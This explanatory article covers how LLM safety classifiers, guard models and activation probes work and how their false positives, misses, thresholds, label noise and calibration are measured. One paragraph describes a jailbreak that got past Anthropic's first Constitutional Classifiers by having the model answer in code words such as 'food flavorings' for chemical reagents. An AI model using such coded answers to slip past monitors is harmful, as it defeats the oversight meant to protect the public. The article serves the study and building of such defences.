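# Limitations of LLM safety classifiers: false positives, false negatives and the difficulty of detecting unfaithful text

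## What safety classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for a defined harm and flags it when the score passes a set threshold. Developers run safety classifiers alongside large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to detect requests for dangerous help, abusive language, and answers that misstate their source documents. A false positive occurs when the classifier flags text that doesn't contain the harm, and a false negative, or miss, occurs when it fails to flag text that does. Reducing one type of error usually increases the other. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available classifier for prompts, explains that a classifier that relies on keywords catches many unsafe prompts but also blocks legitimate questions that use the same words, while a more permissive one lets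 unsafe requests through.

### Where classifiers sit, and why

A classifier can read the prompt, the response, or both, depending on the harm it is meant to detect. A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety training through the prompt, so a jailbreak detector has to read the prompt. Abusive language can appear in the prompt or the response. To detect an unfaithful answer, a classifier has to compare the response with its source, which is normally in the prompt. Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, assign classifiers this way in a library they built at IBM Research.

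Classifiers that check a model's input and output separately can miss harm that is only apparent when the two are read together. Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers", trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules, worked this way. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how attackers got around them by having the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Such an answer looks harmless without the prompt that set up the code. Anthropic therefore switched to a single classifier that reads the output together with the input. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it increased computation by 50%.

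Developers add classifiers mainly because training models to refuse fails too often. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current refusal training, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is not robust enough to stop misuse by itself. In Anthropic's tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unguarded model, compared with 4.4% once the first-generation classifiers were in place. Refusal training has improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, whose hacking ability the company rates as critical, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still fails to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and after-the-fact detection.

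There are also practical reasons to use a separate classifier. An organisation that runs somebody else's model may lack the money, data or access to retrain it, as Achintalwar and colleagues point out, and fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its existing safety training. A separate classifier avoids both problems. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later IBM system, adds that a safeguard inside the model may share the model's blind spots.

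### Four kinds of classifier

The oldest kind of safety classifier is a small language model, often a relative of BERT, a 2018 model that analyses text but does not generate it. Developers collect thousands of texts, have people label them safe or unsafe, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but developers must retrain it when the policy changes.

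A guard model is a safety classifier that developers build from a full language model. Meta's Llama Guard established the usual design in 2023. The developer gives the model a list of hazard categories along with the text, and the model returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names any categories violated. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Models of that size need a graphics processor, because an ordinary processor takes on the order of seconds to produce a verdict.

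OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes any written policy and the content to judge, reasons step by step, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and later revise it without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that reasoning is slow and compute-intensive, taking up to 16% of total compute in some of the company's launches. A general language model can also judge content from a prompt, without special training (an LLM judge), though a vague policy may not help it much. In *ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 judged about 1,800 exchanges and was right 65.1% of the time, with or without a coarse description of what counted as unsafe. GPT-4 is now an old model, and even it might have done better with a more detailed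 policy.

A probe works differently, since it does not read the text at all. As a language model processes a prompt it computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word), a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, one averages the activations over all tokens to get a vector x̄, weights it by a learned vector w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ. The probe flags the prompt if

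σ(w · x̄ + b) > τ

where τ is the threshold. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. On prompts about cyberattacks, the best probes in the study performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Developers increasingly combine different kinds of classifier. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and pass the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide. Anthropic uses a probe to screen all traffic and escalate suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. A false positive from the probe therefore leads to extra computation rather than an immediate refusal, so the probe can be set to flag liberally. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet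 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic estimates that it added roughly 1% to compute. The abstract of the underlying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives a refusal rate of 0.036%, apparently for a version without the probe.

### IBM's detector library

Achintalwar and colleagues describe a library of ten small classifiers, which they call detectors. Four deal with hateful or discriminatory language: explicit hate and profanity; implicit hate, where the hostility is veiled; stigma, as in a remark about not hiring a babysitter because of her facial scars; and ambiguous gender, as when "she" could mean either the CEO or the assistant. An ambiguous pronoun is hardly harmful in the way a slur is, but the team worried that it might lead to biased text later. Two detectors depend on the setting, one for breaches of social norms and one for topics that an operator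 has banned. Another two look for unfaithful text and AI-written text. The last two look for covertly unsafe advice, such as lighting a match to find a gas leak, and for attempts at jailbreaking or prompt injection.

To build a detector, the team gathered or generated labelled examples and fine-tuned a BERT-like model on them. An automated search over network designs produced a model with about 30 million parameters that kept 95% of the accuracy of a standard BERT-sized model and ran seven times faster on an ordinary processor. Getting data was harder, because public datasets existed for implicit hate and covertly unsafe advice but almost none for stigma. The team therefore prompted language models to write examples based on stigmas from the psychology literature and labelled the results by hand.

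The faithfulness detector is a much larger model, DeBERTa-v3-large. The team trained it on about 22,500 synthetic examples made from question-answering datasets and on two public collections of sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled for whether the first sentence entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is.

IBM ran the explicit-hate, implicit-hate and stigma detectors in an internal laboratory with more than 25,000 users, and also used the explicit-hate detector to filter the training data of its Granite models. A single guard model, Granite Guardian, has since taken over much of this work. It checks for social bias, profanity, jailbreaks and unsupported claims, among other things, and IBM describes the current version, 4.1, as a direct replacement for the earlier 3.3 8B. IBM also still uses small detectors in OneShield, which runs them in parallel so that a user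 waits only as long as the slowest one takes.

Outside IBM, researchers in 2026 compare guard models including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Nvidia's NemoGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before they answer, adds PolyGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and another Alibaba family, YuFeng-XGuard. Google uses probes in Gemini, Anthropic uses them in Claude, and OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6.

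### Toxic text and unfaithful text

Toxic text insults, degrades or expresses hatred of a person or group. Achintalwar and colleagues give the example "She is a real b*tch" for their explicit-hate detector. A reader can recognize such text as abusive without consulting another document.

Unfaithful text contradicts its source or makes claims the source doesn't support. IBM illustrates this in its Granite Guardian documentation with a short passage about Andy Warhol's film *Eat*. According to the passage, Jonas Mekas, who was born on December 24, 1922, first showed the film on July 16, 1964. The unfaithful answer gives the date of the showing as December 24, 1922. Its wording isn't offensive, and the wrong date appears in the source.

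Unfaithfulness differs from factual error. If the passage had misprinted the date of the screening, an answer that repeated the misprint would be faithful but false. Adding that Warhol was born in Pittsburgh would make an answer unfaithful, even though the statement is true, because the passage does not mention it. Researchers also use "faithfulness" for a separate question, which is whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it actually reached its answer.

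### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 texts, 100 of which careful human readers have found harmful. The numbers are invented, but the proportion is realistic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Five measures follow from the four counts in the middle:

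- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags: 45/900, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80/125, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the two classes: (80% + 95%)/2, or 87.5%.

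Accuracy would be 93.5%, compared with 90% for a classifier that never flagged anything. Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, more than a third of all flags would be wrong, because harmless texts greatly outnumber harmful ones. If the base rate (the share of texts that are harmful) were lower, precision would fall further without any change in the classifier.

Published results rarely include all of these measures, but readers can sometimes calculate the missing ones from the rest. On its main test set, IBM's implicit-hate detector had a precision of 0.616, a recall of 0.724 and a balanced accuracy of 0.747. Doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting the recall gives 0.77, the share of harmless texts that the detector did not flag, so its false-positive rate on that set was about 23%.

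F1 deserves particular caution because it ignores the harmless texts that the classifier correctly let through. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces the guard model LLaDA-Guard, reports an F1 of 84.91 out of 100 for its own model, 84.83 for WildGuard and a lower score for Llama Guard 4. On a separate set of harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as "how to kill a mosquito", WildGuard let through only 77.03%, while Llama Guard 4 let through 93.21%. Someone running a service for the general public might well prefer Llama Guard 4 to WildGuard despite its lower F1.

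All of these measures depend on where the developer sets the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless text in which the harmful text has the higher score. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means that every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, 2024) reports 0.871 for harmful content and 0.854 on benchmarks for answers drawn from retrieved documents. These figures come from different test sets, so the small gap between them is weak evidence of which harm is harder to catch. IBM's earlier faithfulness detector averaged 0.822 over nine benchmarks, ranging from 0.751 to 0.892. A classifier with a good AUROC can still have a poorly chosen threshold, and its score of 0.9 means a 90% chance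 of harm only if the scores are calibrated.

Swapping the positive class, the class that the test counts as a "hit", changes every measure except plain accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC. If "harmless" is the positive class in the table, precision becomes 855/875, recall becomes 855/900, and F1 rises from 0.71 to 0.96 for the same classifier. Zhang and colleagues report F1 with each class as the positive one. On their test set, Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, had an F1 of 65.7 for safe responses and 18.7 for unsafe ones.

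Which class counts as positive is usually obvious for toxicity, but not for faithfulness. Granite Guardian answers "yes" when it finds a risk, so an unfaithful answer is the positive class and a false positive is a faithful answer flagged as unfaithful. Some other faithfulness tools score how well the source supports a claim and treat "supported" as positive. For these tools, a false positive is an unfaithful claim that the tool has passed, which anyone used to toxicity filters would call a false negative. Before comparing the false-positive rates of two faithfulness tools, one has to check which class each tool counts as positive and, if they differ, recompute the rates from the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

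## Deciding what counts as harm and labelling examples

Recall, precision and the other measures compare a classifier's flags with labels assigned by people or sometimes other models. If those labels rest on a definition of harm that the operator doesn't share, the classifier will make errors from the operator's point of view, however well it learns them. For *ShieldLM*, Zhang and colleagues put 420 provocative questions to a chatbot and had people judge the answers under two sets of rules. They judged 9.8% of the answers unsafe under the loose rules and 25.7% under the strict ones. If every answer that broke the loose rules also broke the strict ones, a classifier that applied the loose rules perfectly would have a recall of only 38% for an operator who wanted the strict ones.

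### Lost context and subjective annotation

Achintalwar and colleagues describe two difficulties they consider inherent in building detectors like IBM's. The first is missing context. A moderator may need to know who wrote a post, what the writer meant and the circumstances to judge whether it breaks a platform's rules, but a training example often consists of the text alone. The second is that annotation is subjective. Two careful people can apply the same definition to the same sentence and choose different labels, and the classifier learns whichever label ends up in the dataset.

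IBM's stigma detector faced both difficulties. The team defined its target as text that might perpetuate discrimination or stigmatization based on a group characteristic. The words "might perpetuate" require annotators to guess how a sentence will affect its readers. Stigma also varies between societies, so a trait that discredits someone in one community may not discredit them in another. Annotators can't rely on vocabulary alone, because affected communities may have their own ways of talking about a stigma, and writers may avoid the obvious words because of the stigma itself.

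To create synthetic training examples for the detector, the team gave a language model three to five examples to imitate and told it to continue the pattern with different groups affected by stigmas. Annotators then had to label sentences such as "People from other countries do not have the same values as us." Another sentence claimed that no one with an intellectual disability could do "the job."

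A manager might say the first sentence to explain why she won't hire immigrants, and an immigrant might say it with a sigh, imitating the manager. A teacher might write it on the board for a class to analyse, and a lawyer might quote it in court as evidence against an employer. In the second sentence, nobody knows what "the job" is.

With a real post, an annotator could check the original conversation. A language model wrote these sentences, so there is no speaker, listener or job to look up. The annotator has to imagine a setting, and the label depends on it. Most people would probably call both sentences stigmatizing, which may be good enough for filtering a chatbot's own statements, but a detector trained on that label could easily flag the lawyer too. Questions about dangerous biology raise a similar problem, since a student and an attacker may use the same words.

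### How often annotators disagree

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation, while most datasets have three to five. Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political views and endorsements, and a single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

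A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert found the conversation unsafe in 30% of all cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. A classifier that reproduced the crowd's majority verdict perfectly would therefore be 66% accurate by the expert labels, and most of its apparent errors would be false negatives.

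Neither set of labels is clearly better. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied company policy more strictly, while the crowd's labels may be closer to what ordinary users would object to. Raters would probably disagree less about ordinary conversations than about ones that people had steered towards harmful content. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere differences of opinion from careless rating or badly designed questions.

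Some of the disagreement is related to the annotators' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism and answer questions about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", five contained harmless swearing, and five were in African American English. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale statistically accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. The annotators' race made less difference. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale of offensiveness, and white annotators gave them 3.59.

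More conservative annotators were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could learn to flag harmless posts in that dialect. The first study used only fifteen hand-picked posts, but a second study with 173 annotators and 571 posts found similar associations for anti-Black language. Each post in the second study had six ratings. A dataset that stores only the average rating leaves out the annotators' beliefs, and six other annotators might have produced a different average.

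Newer datasets have the same problem. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected fresh human labels for prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guard models, and 27.5% of the prompts switched between harmful and harmless. The project had deliberately chosen prompts that a strong guard model got wrong, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably lower. On 225 prompts with labels from several people, the annotators' kappa was 0.55. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

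κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both annotators called half of the prompts harmful, c would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they agreed on 77.5% of the prompts.

Language models also disagree when they label examples. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from another public dataset, BeaverTails, even when both models came from the same family. The paper predicts that human annotators would disagree more often, based on earlier studies of safety labelling. People also disagree about whether an answer is faithful to its source, though for partly different reasons.

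### What wrong labels do to a test score

Suppose that 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random. A perfect classifier will disagree with every wrong label, so it will appear to be 90% accurate. More generally, let a be the classifier's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. If the classifier's errors and the label errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

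The first term covers texts on which the classifier and the label are both right, and the second covers texts on which both are wrong and therefore agree. When e is 10%, a true accuracy of 95% is measured as 86%, and one of 90% as 82%. The gap between two such classifiers shrinks from five points to four, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance in the choice of test texts.

The effect on recall can be much larger when harm is rare. Take 1,000 texts again, 100 of them harmful, and flip 10% of the labels in each class. Ten harmful texts now carry the label "harmless", and 90 harmless texts carry the label "harmful". A perfect classifier flags exactly the 100 texts that really are harmful:

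| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label says harmful | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Label says harmless | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The classifier's apparent precision is 90%, but its apparent recall is 90/180, or 50%, and its F1 is 0.64. Anyone who trusted the labels would conclude that it missed half of the harmful texts. Rereading a sample of a classifier's supposed misses is therefore worthwhile before retraining it to catch more.

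An error rate of 10% is plausible. Two annotators who each mislabel 10% of texts at random will disagree on 18% of them (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), which is within the range of disagreement rates for the pairs of models on BeaverTails.

Real labelling errors are seldom purely random, and shared errors can raise a classifier's score instead of lowering it. If the same group of people labels the training set and the test set, a classifier can learn their leanings and be marked correct for repeating them. A classifier that copied the DICES crowd would score 100% against the crowd's labels but 66% against the experts'. Broad comparisons between chatbots may be more robust than individual verdicts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, used three automated safety judges whose pairwise kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. The trends, averaged over many answers,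 were still broadly the same whichever judge it used.

### Narrower definitions and more labels

Achintalwar and colleagues suggest narrowing the definition first. A team would find out which stigmas matter where the detector will run, study how the people concerned talk about them, and build a detector for that setting rather than one for all stigma. Annotators would have to guess less, though the detector would miss stigmas outside its scope. These are plans for future work that the paper doesn't test.

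For *ShieldLM*, Zhang and colleagues reread 50 cases in which GPT-4 and the human label disagreed, and judged 42% of them controversial. In one kind of controversial case, the user expresses a biased opinion and the chatbot changes the subject without correcting it. Whether that is safe depends on a standard that nobody had written down. A finer definition of harm could settle such cases, but it would leave more than half of the disagreements in this small sample unexplained.

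Collecting several labels per text works well against careless mistakes. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of texts independently, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%, and with five annotators it is wrong on less than 1%. This calculation fails when annotators share a bias or hold different views of what is harmful. Adding more people from the same pool then gives a more precise estimate of that pool's majority opinion, but a different pool may have a different majority. Achintalwar and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting annotators with different backgrounds. This can make the labels less consistent, since Aroyo and colleagues found much more disagreement in a diverse pool.

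Relabelling training data can improve a classifier, though perhaps not by much. *Paved with True Intents* relabelled WildGuardMix prompts, changing more than a quarter of the labels. Training on the new labels instead of the originals raised mean F1 on held-out data from 0.800 to 0.811, but the held-out labels may also contain errors.

A dataset can also keep every rater's vote instead of reducing the votes to one label. A tester can then treat missing a text that 95% of raters call unsafe as a serious error, and missing one that splits them 55 to 45 as a matter of policy. Developers can also train classifiers on the individual votes. Aroyo and colleagues cite Davani and others, who trained one network to predict each rater's label separately and improved its performance on hate speech.

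*ShieldLM* records both the disagreement and the reason for it. Annotators could label a response safe, unsafe or controversial, and for each controversial response they had to write a loose rule that would make it safe and a strict rule that would make it unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" verdict. A service still has to decide whether to show users a controversial answer, and a tester who needs a yes or no has to decide how to count it. *AdaGuard* (2026), which compares guard models on policies written by users, counts Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as violations.

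### Classifiers that read a policy

A developer can also supply the definition of harm as a written policy when the classifier runs, instead of building it into the training labels. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, its classifier of this type, for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk. To test whether such a classifier follows the policy, a developer has to change the policy, keep the text the same and check whether the verdict changes accordingly.

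Zhang and colleagues tested this with their loose and strict rules. GPT-4 gave the intended verdict in 87.1% of cases under the loose rules but in only 50.0% under the strict ones. The first figure is weak evidence that GPT-4 followed the rules, because a model that ignored them and called everything safe would score 100% under the loose rules and 0% under the strict ones. ShieldLM, which the team fine-tuned on examples with rules attached, scored 88.6% and 93.4% respectively. On three outside test sets, adding rules that ShieldLM had not seen in training raised its average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.0%. GPT-4 improved by a similar amount, but the older GPT-3.5 got slightly worse. A written policy can therefore change verdicts in the intended direction if the model is good at applying it.

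Training for the task helps newer models as well. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once and had to match OpenAI's reference label for every one. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did this for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from and 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking. It still got at least one policy wrong on more than half of the texts, but OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it supplied with each text, so the error rate for a single policy could be quite low.

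Longer policies are harder to apply because their rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty, and asked for a complete list of the rules that the conversation violated. At the easiest level, each rule applies independently. The next level adds exceptions, which waive a rule in certain circumstances, and conditions, which tighten it. In one conversation about a named person's social-media posts, a question about location data triggers a requirement to get written consent, which makes an otherwise acceptable answer a violation. The hardest level rewrites the policy in invented terms so that models can't rely on prior knowledge of safety rules.

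The best model, GPT-5.5, produced exactly the right list in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels. A single mistake makes the whole list wrong, so these figures understate the model's accuracy on individual rules. The policies average about 20 rules each, and a model that judged 20 rules independently with 97% accuracy would get the whole list right 54% of the time. With 90% accuracy, it would do so 12% of the time. Detecting whether a conversation breaks any rule at all is easier, but an operator who wants to tell users which rule they broke should expect frequent mistakes with a complicated policy.

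Some guard models take a policy as input but keep their own fixed list of hazard categories. According to *AdaGuard*, Qwen3Guard-Gen is one of them. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on varying policies, with labels that change when the policy changes, so that an operator can narrow, widen or replace the rules later. A classifier's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it followed the policy. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that don't reflect the policy it was supposed to apply.

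The operator has to choose a policy, even if the classifier follows it exactly. If the experts and the crowd in DICES each wrote down their own standard, the operator would have to pick one. The classifier may also need context that the policy doesn't provide. A rule might prohibit demeaning remarks about disabled people except when someone quotes such remarks to criticize them, but the classifier can't apply the exception to IBM's second sentence without the surrounding text. Testing the classifier also requires people to label examples under the policy, and they may interpret it differently. The DICES raters often disagreed, even though they all answered the same written questions.

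## Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold of the classifier in the earlier table would remove some of its 45 false positives, but probably some of its 80 correct flags too, and lowering it would do the reverse. Neither change affects how the classifier ranks the texts. As long as some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones, every threshold leaves errors, and only a classifier that ranks the texts better can reduce both false positives and false negatives at once.

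A classifier can score most unsafe text above safe text and still miss much of it if the threshold is set badly. *Safety Reconstructed* measured the F1 of 13 guard models at a threshold of 0.5, along with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision across all thresholds. On one set of chatbot answers, roughly half of them unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC of 90.94 but an F1 of only 26.19, both out of 100. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 67. ShieldGemma mostly scored unsafe answers higher than safe ones, but most of the unsafe answers still fell below 0.5, so a lower threshold would have raised its F1 considerably.

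There is also a limit to how well a classifier can rank texts. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which is a text's probability among harmful texts divided by its probability among harmless ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score gives a higher recall at the same false-positive rate.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 900 of the harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 900/10,890, or about 8%, so about 11 out of 12 flags are wrong. On a test set in which half of the requests were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of about 99%.

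The ratio of correct to false flags depends on two things:

correct flags / false flags = (recall / false-positive rate) × (harmful texts / harmless texts)

Here the first factor is 90 and the second is 1/999, so the ratio of correct flags to false ones is about 0.09. A precision of 50% requires a ratio of 1. With 900 correct flags, the classifier could raise only 900 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. Better recall would hardly help. At the original false-positive rate, a classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful requests would still have a precision of only 9%.

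A developer can lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but this also lowers recall. If recall fell to 60%, the classifier would make 600 correct flags, and the false-positive rate would have to be 0.06% to give the same 50% precision.

Some classifiers leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. Because so many of the highest scores are tied, no threshold separates the stronger cases from the weaker ones, and the model kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning can improve accuracy but hurt recall at strict thresholds.

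### Weighing the two errors

A precision of 8% may be excellent or useless, depending on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, f the cost of flagging a harmless text, and m the cost of missing a harmful one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p)f, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Letting it through has an expected cost of pm. The operator should flag the text if

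(1 − p)f < pm

which is equivalent to

p > f / (f + m)

For a mild harm, such as a rude joke, an operator might consider blocking a harmless message three times as bad as letting a rude one through. The threshold is then 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. For a catastrophic harm, such as help with a biological weapon, the operator might consider a false negative 10,000 times as bad as a false positive. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 10,000), or about 0.01%, and the operator would accept almost 10,000 false positives to stop one harmful request.

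If the 1,000 harmful requests in the million are rude jokes, the 9,990 false positives do about 30 times as much harm as missing every joke would, so the operator would do better to switch the classifier off than to run it at that threshold. If they are requests for biological weapons, each of the 900 correct flags prevents as much harm as 10,000 false positives cause, so even one would justify all 9,990. A false positive does much less harm if the flag only triggers a second check, as with Anthropic's probe, than if it blocks the user.

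Developers who choose a threshold by maximizing F1 ignore these differences, because F1 gives a false positive and a miss the same weight, whatever the harm. Achintalwar and colleagues focus mainly on F1 for IBM's implicit-hate detector, even though they argue that a miss is worse for the end user. If a classifier's scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best achievable F1. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) use this known result in *Just Ask Jev* to interpret their thresholds. A calibrated classifier whose best F1 is 0.80 would therefore get a threshold of 0.40, whether it detects rude jokes or biological weapons. By the cost rule, 0.40 is right only if a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false positive.

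Setting the threshold by weighing misses against false positives is harder for catastrophic harms. People may disagree by a factor of a hundred about how bad a miss would be, and the threshold shifts almost as much. It is also hard to check whether a score of 0.01% is accurate, because someone would have to label tens of thousands of texts with that score to find a few harmful ones. A developer may therefore decide how many false positives are tolerable and accept the resulting recall, or err on the side of flagging, as Anthropic deliberately did with Claude Fable 5.

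### Overconfident scores

The cost rule needs real probabilities. If a classifier gives a score of 80% to texts of which only 50% are harmful, an operator with a threshold of 75% will flag all of them and should flag none. The usual measure of this problem is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the classifier's verdicts into B bins by confidence, for example 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are right:

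ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total number of verdicts, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 verdicts have an average confidence of 98% but are right 88% of the time, while the other 200 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 65% of the time. The ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9 percentage points.

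A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. One that gave every request in the example a 0.1% probability of harm would have an ECE of zero but couldn't identify the harmful ones. Because ECE is an average, it can also be low despite a large error near a threshold where few scores fall.

Most guard models don't output a probability, but a developer can calculate one. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every word it could write next. The developer takes the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" and converts them into two probabilities that add up to 100%.

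Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were clearly overconfident. On one set of prompts, most of their verdicts had a confidence of 90–100%, far more than their accuracy justified. One version of Nvidia's Aegis Guard was also overconfident, but less so. Averaged over the ordinary prompt datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. For responses, MD-Judge had the lowest ECE, at 11.4%.

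A model can classify prompts well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written as jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%, so an operator could have used its verdicts on those prompts but not its probabilities.

### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Temperature scaling divides both logits by the same number T before converting them into probabilities. A T greater than 1 pulls the probabilities towards 50%. If the logit for "unsafe" is 4 higher than the logit for "safe", the probability of harm is 98% without scaling and 88% with T = 2. The developer chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples.

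Temperature scaling doesn't change how a classifier ranks texts, or any verdict at a threshold of 50%, so it can't make the classifier better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. It helps an operator who has chosen a threshold by weighing false positives against false negatives and needs to know which raw score corresponds to it.

Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small dataset and used it on all the others. On responses, average ECE fell by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points for eight of the nine models, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. On prompts, the method made little difference except for the original Llama Guard, whose ECE fell from 28.5% to 26.3%. These are small gains for models that were off by 15 to 25 points.

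Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard model an input without content, such as a single space, and records the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". *UniGuard* (2026) describes the same check as a way to find a guard model's default preference. The developer then divides the probabilities for each real text by those for the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

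Contextual calibration reduced average ECE on prompts by up to 2.9 points for five of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested, but raised it from 14.4% to 24.1% for the sixth, WildGuard. WildGuard had rated the single space 99.5% safe, which is reasonable for a blank message, but the method treats that rating as bias. The correction would change a 90% safe rating from WildGuard to about 4%. On responses, it increased ECE for seven of the nine models, including MD-Judge, where ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Without labelled examples to check the result, a developer could easily make a guard model worse.

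### Calibration on new data

Newer guard models are still miscalibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 4 had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.7% on held-out data, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3. The largest Qwen3Guard had 13.8%, and LLaDA-Guard had the lowest, at 8.75%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Qwen3Guard's was 3.2% on one and 26.9% on another, so operators can't assume that a published figure will hold for their own users.

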